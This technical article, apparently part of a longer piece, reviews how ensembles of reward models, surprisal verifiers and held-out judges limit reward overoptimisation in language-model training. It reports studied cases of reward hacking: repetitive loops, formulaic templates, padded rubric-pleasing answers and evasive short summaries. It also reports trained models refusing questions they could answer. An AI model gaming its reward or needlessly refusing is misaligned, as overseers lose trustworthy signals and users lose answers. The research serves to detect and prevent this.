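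Averaging doesn't restore variety either, because the combined reward still has no entropy term.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two more cautious rules on groups of reward models. One uses the lowest reward in the group. The other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$r = \bar r - \lambda \,\mathrm{Var}(r_1, \dots, r_J).$$

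The table applies these rules to invented surprisal rewards from three verifiers, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Response | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | −1.10 | −1.20 | −1.30 | −1.20 | −1.30 | −1.20 |
| Answer that exploits A | −0.10 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.10 | −1.70 | −1.35 |
| Loop | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

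The mean still ranks the exploit slightly above the good answer, because A's error is large enough to outweigh the other two verifiers' scores. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank the good answer above the exploit. The loop ranks first under every rule, and the variance penalty has little effect on it because the verifiers give it similar scores.

One verifier that scores loops poorly could change this, but only under a cautious rule. If C gave the loop −3, the mean would be −1.05 and the loop would still score best. The minimum would be −3 and the penalised score −2.00, both the worst in the table. So if the reward is the minimum, it could be enough to train one verifier to assign repetition low probability, as unlikelihood training might do.

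However, taking the minimum score can penalise a good answer that names an obscure person. The answer may have high surprisal under a verifier whose training data didn't include the name, and higher scores from the other verifiers can't compensate. The scores must also be on the same scale. A verifier that splits text into shorter tokens usually gives lower surprisal per token, so its score would seldom be the minimum. Dividing total surprisal by the number of characters should remove most of that difference.

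### Early results with reward models

Most evidence on these rules comes from reward models trained on preferences. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard of quality and trained groups of five much smaller ones, differing only in their random seeds, to imitate its preferences. In the main experiments, they either generated many candidates with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and kept the one with the highest reward, or trained that model on the reward with PPO.

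With up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, true quality did not decline under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. In PPO training, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, a coefficient of 0.2 was needed to eliminate the decline, and this noticeably reduced performance.

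This setup probably favours ensembles. The five reward models imitated another model's preferences, so many of their errors would have come from noisy labels and random seeds, which averaging can reduce. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used mostly human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, so they could compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members didn't.

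Ensembles of reward models helped more when their members were pretrained separately than when they shared pretraining. In a summarisation task with the largest reward models, using a single reward model to choose the best of many candidates gave a win rate of 85.3 per cent against the starting generator. The win rate was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 per cent for one with separate pretraining.

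Some faults survived even in the more diverse ensembles. About 8 per cent of the assistant responses in the preference data used lists, but roughly half of the model's responses did after training. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries instead became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague statement is less likely to be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so no aggregation rule could have exposed them.

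Ensembles also take more compute and memory to train or run. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes less demanding designs, such as one network with several output heads, or a single model made by averaging the weights of several. Models that share more of the network probably share more errors, which would undo part of the benefit. Verifiers for a surprisal reward need no training, so using several existing models from different developers requires only memory and one forward pass for each.

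### How many verifiers the group is worth

Shared errors limit what any number of verifiers can achieve. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Afrin and Shihab use a standard formula for the effective number of independent judges. If $J$ judges have errors of equal size and average correlation $\rho$, the group is worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.6, five judges are worth about 1.5, and no number of them could be worth more than 1.67.

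Searching harder can cancel even that gain. If extreme errors are rare enough and a generator keeps the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates, Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's score overstates its quality on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v \ln K},$$

where $v$ measures the spread of the group's average error and any constant error for the prompt is left out. Replacing one judge with the five in the example lowers this limit by 18 per cent. Going from 8 candidates to 64 raises it by 41 per cent.

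Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for training with a KL penalty. When a generator is trained on the average of $n$ randomly drawn reward models, its quality approaches that of a generator trained on the average of all such models, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Training approaches the ideal result if the average of all such models is unbiased, but any bias they share remains however many are added. For surprisal, adding verifiers would bring the reward closer to how predictable the text is to a typical language model, and loops are very predictable to such models.

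### Groups that failed together

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) reports the closest experiment to using a group of surprisal verifiers. Its reward is also a log-probability, but of an evaluator answering "Yes" when asked whether the generator's answer is correct. On school mathematics problems, a Qwen generator with four billion parameters improved from about 30 per cent accuracy to over 90 per cent without using any answer key.

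With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The reasoning became formulaic, with empty claims that the answer was the only logical one, and some responses repeated the final answer excessively. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the generator and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way, because the generator found templates that most of the evaluators scored highly.

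A little outside information helped far more than extra evaluators. When the evaluator's prompt included the correct answer for 10 per cent of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1 per cent, it declined only slightly. The logarithm may explain why so few answers were enough. A wrong answer that convinces the evaluator might have a "Yes" probability of 0.9, for a reward of −0.1. If the evaluator can see the correct answer, that probability might fall to 0.0001, for a reward of −9.2. One such case could outweigh many small gains elsewhere. (These probabilities are invented.)

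Training with a group of judges can also make a generator fall back on a safe answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if a judge accepted it and 0 otherwise, while "I don't know" always scored 0.5. With lenient judges, the models learned to answer every question, so Yue and Vance also tried stricter thresholds.

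One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the Llama model refused 98 per cent of the questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly and that were outside the training set. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94 per cent of the questions it had refused, so training had not erased this knowledge.

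A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent this. At the same strictness, the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two trained models lost 85 and 95 per cent of the category. The judges came from different developers but often rejected the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time.

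Overall accuracy and the share of refusals were about the same as when Yue and Vance rejected answers at random at the same rate, so the usual measurements didn't show the loss. Counting refusals by type of question would have revealed it. The same test would suit a surprisal reward, which might teach a generator to give stock replies on topics where the verifiers predict text poorly. However, Yue and Vance studied only short factual answers and don't know whether the effect occurs in longer text.

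### A panel that checks one training verifier

Extra models can also serve as judges outside training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. A single LLM verifier decided which criteria a response met, and this determined the reward. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same criteria but never influenced training.

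Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training verifier that all three panel members rejected. This is a cautious estimate of wrongly given credit because it counts only unanimous rejections.

| Training verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

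With the weaker verifier, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. The generator's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger verifier, the benchmark score was still improving at the end.

The stronger verifier made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but of the same kinds. Both verifiers gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated or merely addressed the right topic. This suggests that the verifiers in a group containing both would still have shared many errors.

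The panel's preference also depended on its instructions. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, the three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded including something, so adding material usually helped the score even if it was tedious or wrong.

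Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that takes less compute. They put the rubric in the generator's own prompt, sampled ten responses, and measured how much less probable those responses became when they removed the rubric. The gap narrows as the generator learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Log-probabilities can therefore be informative when training doesn't optimise them directly. The study used only one training run per setting, so the exact timing may vary.

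### When a judge shares a family with a candidate

Panels have their own biases. In September 2026, Awuni and colleagues also measured whether the judges in their test of response order favoured other models from their own family. The judges came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families and made 9,312 judgements on 194 prompts. None evaluated its own responses.

Each of the four judges gave its own family's responses more support than the other three judges gave them, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would be misleading, because some families produce better responses. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen's responses were stronger.

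This preference is closely related to predictability. Judges gave text from their own family an average surprisal of 0.69 nats per token, compared with 1.38 for other text, so its tokens were typically about twice as probable. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated same-family effect fell by 61 per cent. That doesn't mean predictability causes 61 per cent of the bias, partly because adding a variable to this type of model can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons.

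With a surprisal reward, a judge's independence depends on the verifier's model family as well as the generator's. Training makes the generator's text more probable under the verifier, so a judge from the verifier's family might score that text higher even if it were no better. Gorbett and Shirazi avoided the most obvious form of this problem by using a Gemma verifier with GPT and Claude judges.

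The make-up of a panel affects its results. Giving one candidate a judge from its own family changed 18.5 per cent of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across all four families. But a balanced panel can still be inaccurate. On pairs where two human readers agreed, the balanced panel matched them 57.1 per cent of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched them 42.1 per cent of the time. Reporting the results with each family removed in turn would show how much they depend on one judge.

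### What makes judges usefully different

Two judges are useful together if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Training them on different data helps, as the benefit from separate pretraining shows. But models from different developers learn from many of the same texts and can still make the same mistakes, as did the judges that doubted former capitals. Choosing judges from several families reduces favouritism towards one family but doesn't remove errors that all the families share.

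A judge's prompt can matter more than the model behind it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, the same three models reversed their preference when the rubric was removed. For a generator trained on surprisal, one judge could compare overall quality while another checked only for false statements or for advice that would suit any question.

Checks differ most when they use different kinds of signal. All surprisal verifiers measure predictability, so they are likely to favour the same loop whoever trained them, whereas a count of repeated n-grams would penalise it. A fact checker can catch the false claims about Canberra that passed a repetition check, and human readers can notice faults that no one thought to measure. One surprisal verifier with two such checks is probably safer than ten surprisal verifiers, although nobody seems to have made this comparison with a surprisal reward.

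### Verifiers that learn during training

A trainer can also update one verifier as the generator changes, instead of adding more, as VARL does with its discriminator. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to point out one likely mistake in each response, such as a wrong date in a biography, which an outside validator then checks. The critic earns a reward if the mistake is real, and the generator earns one if it isn't.

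When Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3 to 88.9 per cent. A fixed reward model reached 72.3 per cent. Checking every fact reached 86.7 per cent but needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. With RLAC, the share fell slightly at first, to 64.1 per cent, because the critic hadn't yet learned to find important mistakes.

The table shows what happened with the smaller Qwen3-4B when Wu and colleagues froze the critic or replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones.

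| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Updated critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

The generator's share of correct facts was highest with the frozen critic, but partly because it wrote less. With the updated critic, the generator wrote more correct facts than before training. A programming experiment showed why updating the critic helps. As the generator learned to avoid the frozen critic's habits, the share of that critic's proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent in a few rounds. The updated critic's share stayed above 39 per cent.

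The last row shows the main risk, which is that an updated critic learns to match its validator, even where the validator is wrong. Updating the evaluator isn't enough to prevent collapse. Rentschler and Roberts used the generator itself as the single evaluator, so the evaluator changed throughout training, and accuracy still collapsed. The important difference in RLAC is that the updates depend on outside evidence. An updated critic also makes the reward curve harder to read, since a flat curve could mean that both models are improving or that neither is.

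*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of models that operate computers through their screens, describes a similar method called WebRL. It trains the reward model on the current generator's behaviour, so that the training data includes the kind of output the reward model must score. The survey still describes keeping judges reliable under prolonged training as an open problem.

A surprisal verifier could learn in a similar way. Every few hundred updates, a trainer could collect responses that fail a repetition check and use unlikelihood training to raise the verifier's surprisal on them. The generator might then switch to bland prose that passes the check, so the trainer would also need a second source of evidence about quality.

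### What only a held-out judge can detect

The scores alone can't reveal an error that all the verifiers share, however many verifiers supply the reward. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple substitution. Suppose three verifiers each give a response a score of −0.08. Its true quality on the same scale might be −0.08, or it might be −5, with each verifier overrating it by 4.92. Both possibilities produce the same scores, so no calculation that uses only the scores, including a measure of disagreement, can distinguish them.

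A judge that isn't used to train the generator can supply the missing information, provided its errors differ from those of the verifiers used in training. Eisenstein and colleagues compared two such judges, a larger reward model and PaLM 2. The reward model had been trained on the same preference data as the ensemble and was more easily misled. PaLM 2 had never seen that data and revealed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as the generator moved further from its starting point.

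A held-out judge's own errors can look like a mistake shared by the training verifiers. If the judge undervalues short answers, for example, all the verifiers will seem to overrate them. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside checks can distinguish the two cases if the checks' errors are unrelated to each other and to the verifiers' errors. They recommend checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a held-out judge. For open-ended prompts, human ratings of a small random sample could replace the exact test.

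A judge stays independent only if developers use it sparingly. If they choose checkpoints by its score, testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts doesn't remove the judge's biases. A second judge that isn't used to choose checkpoints gives a fairer estimate of quality.
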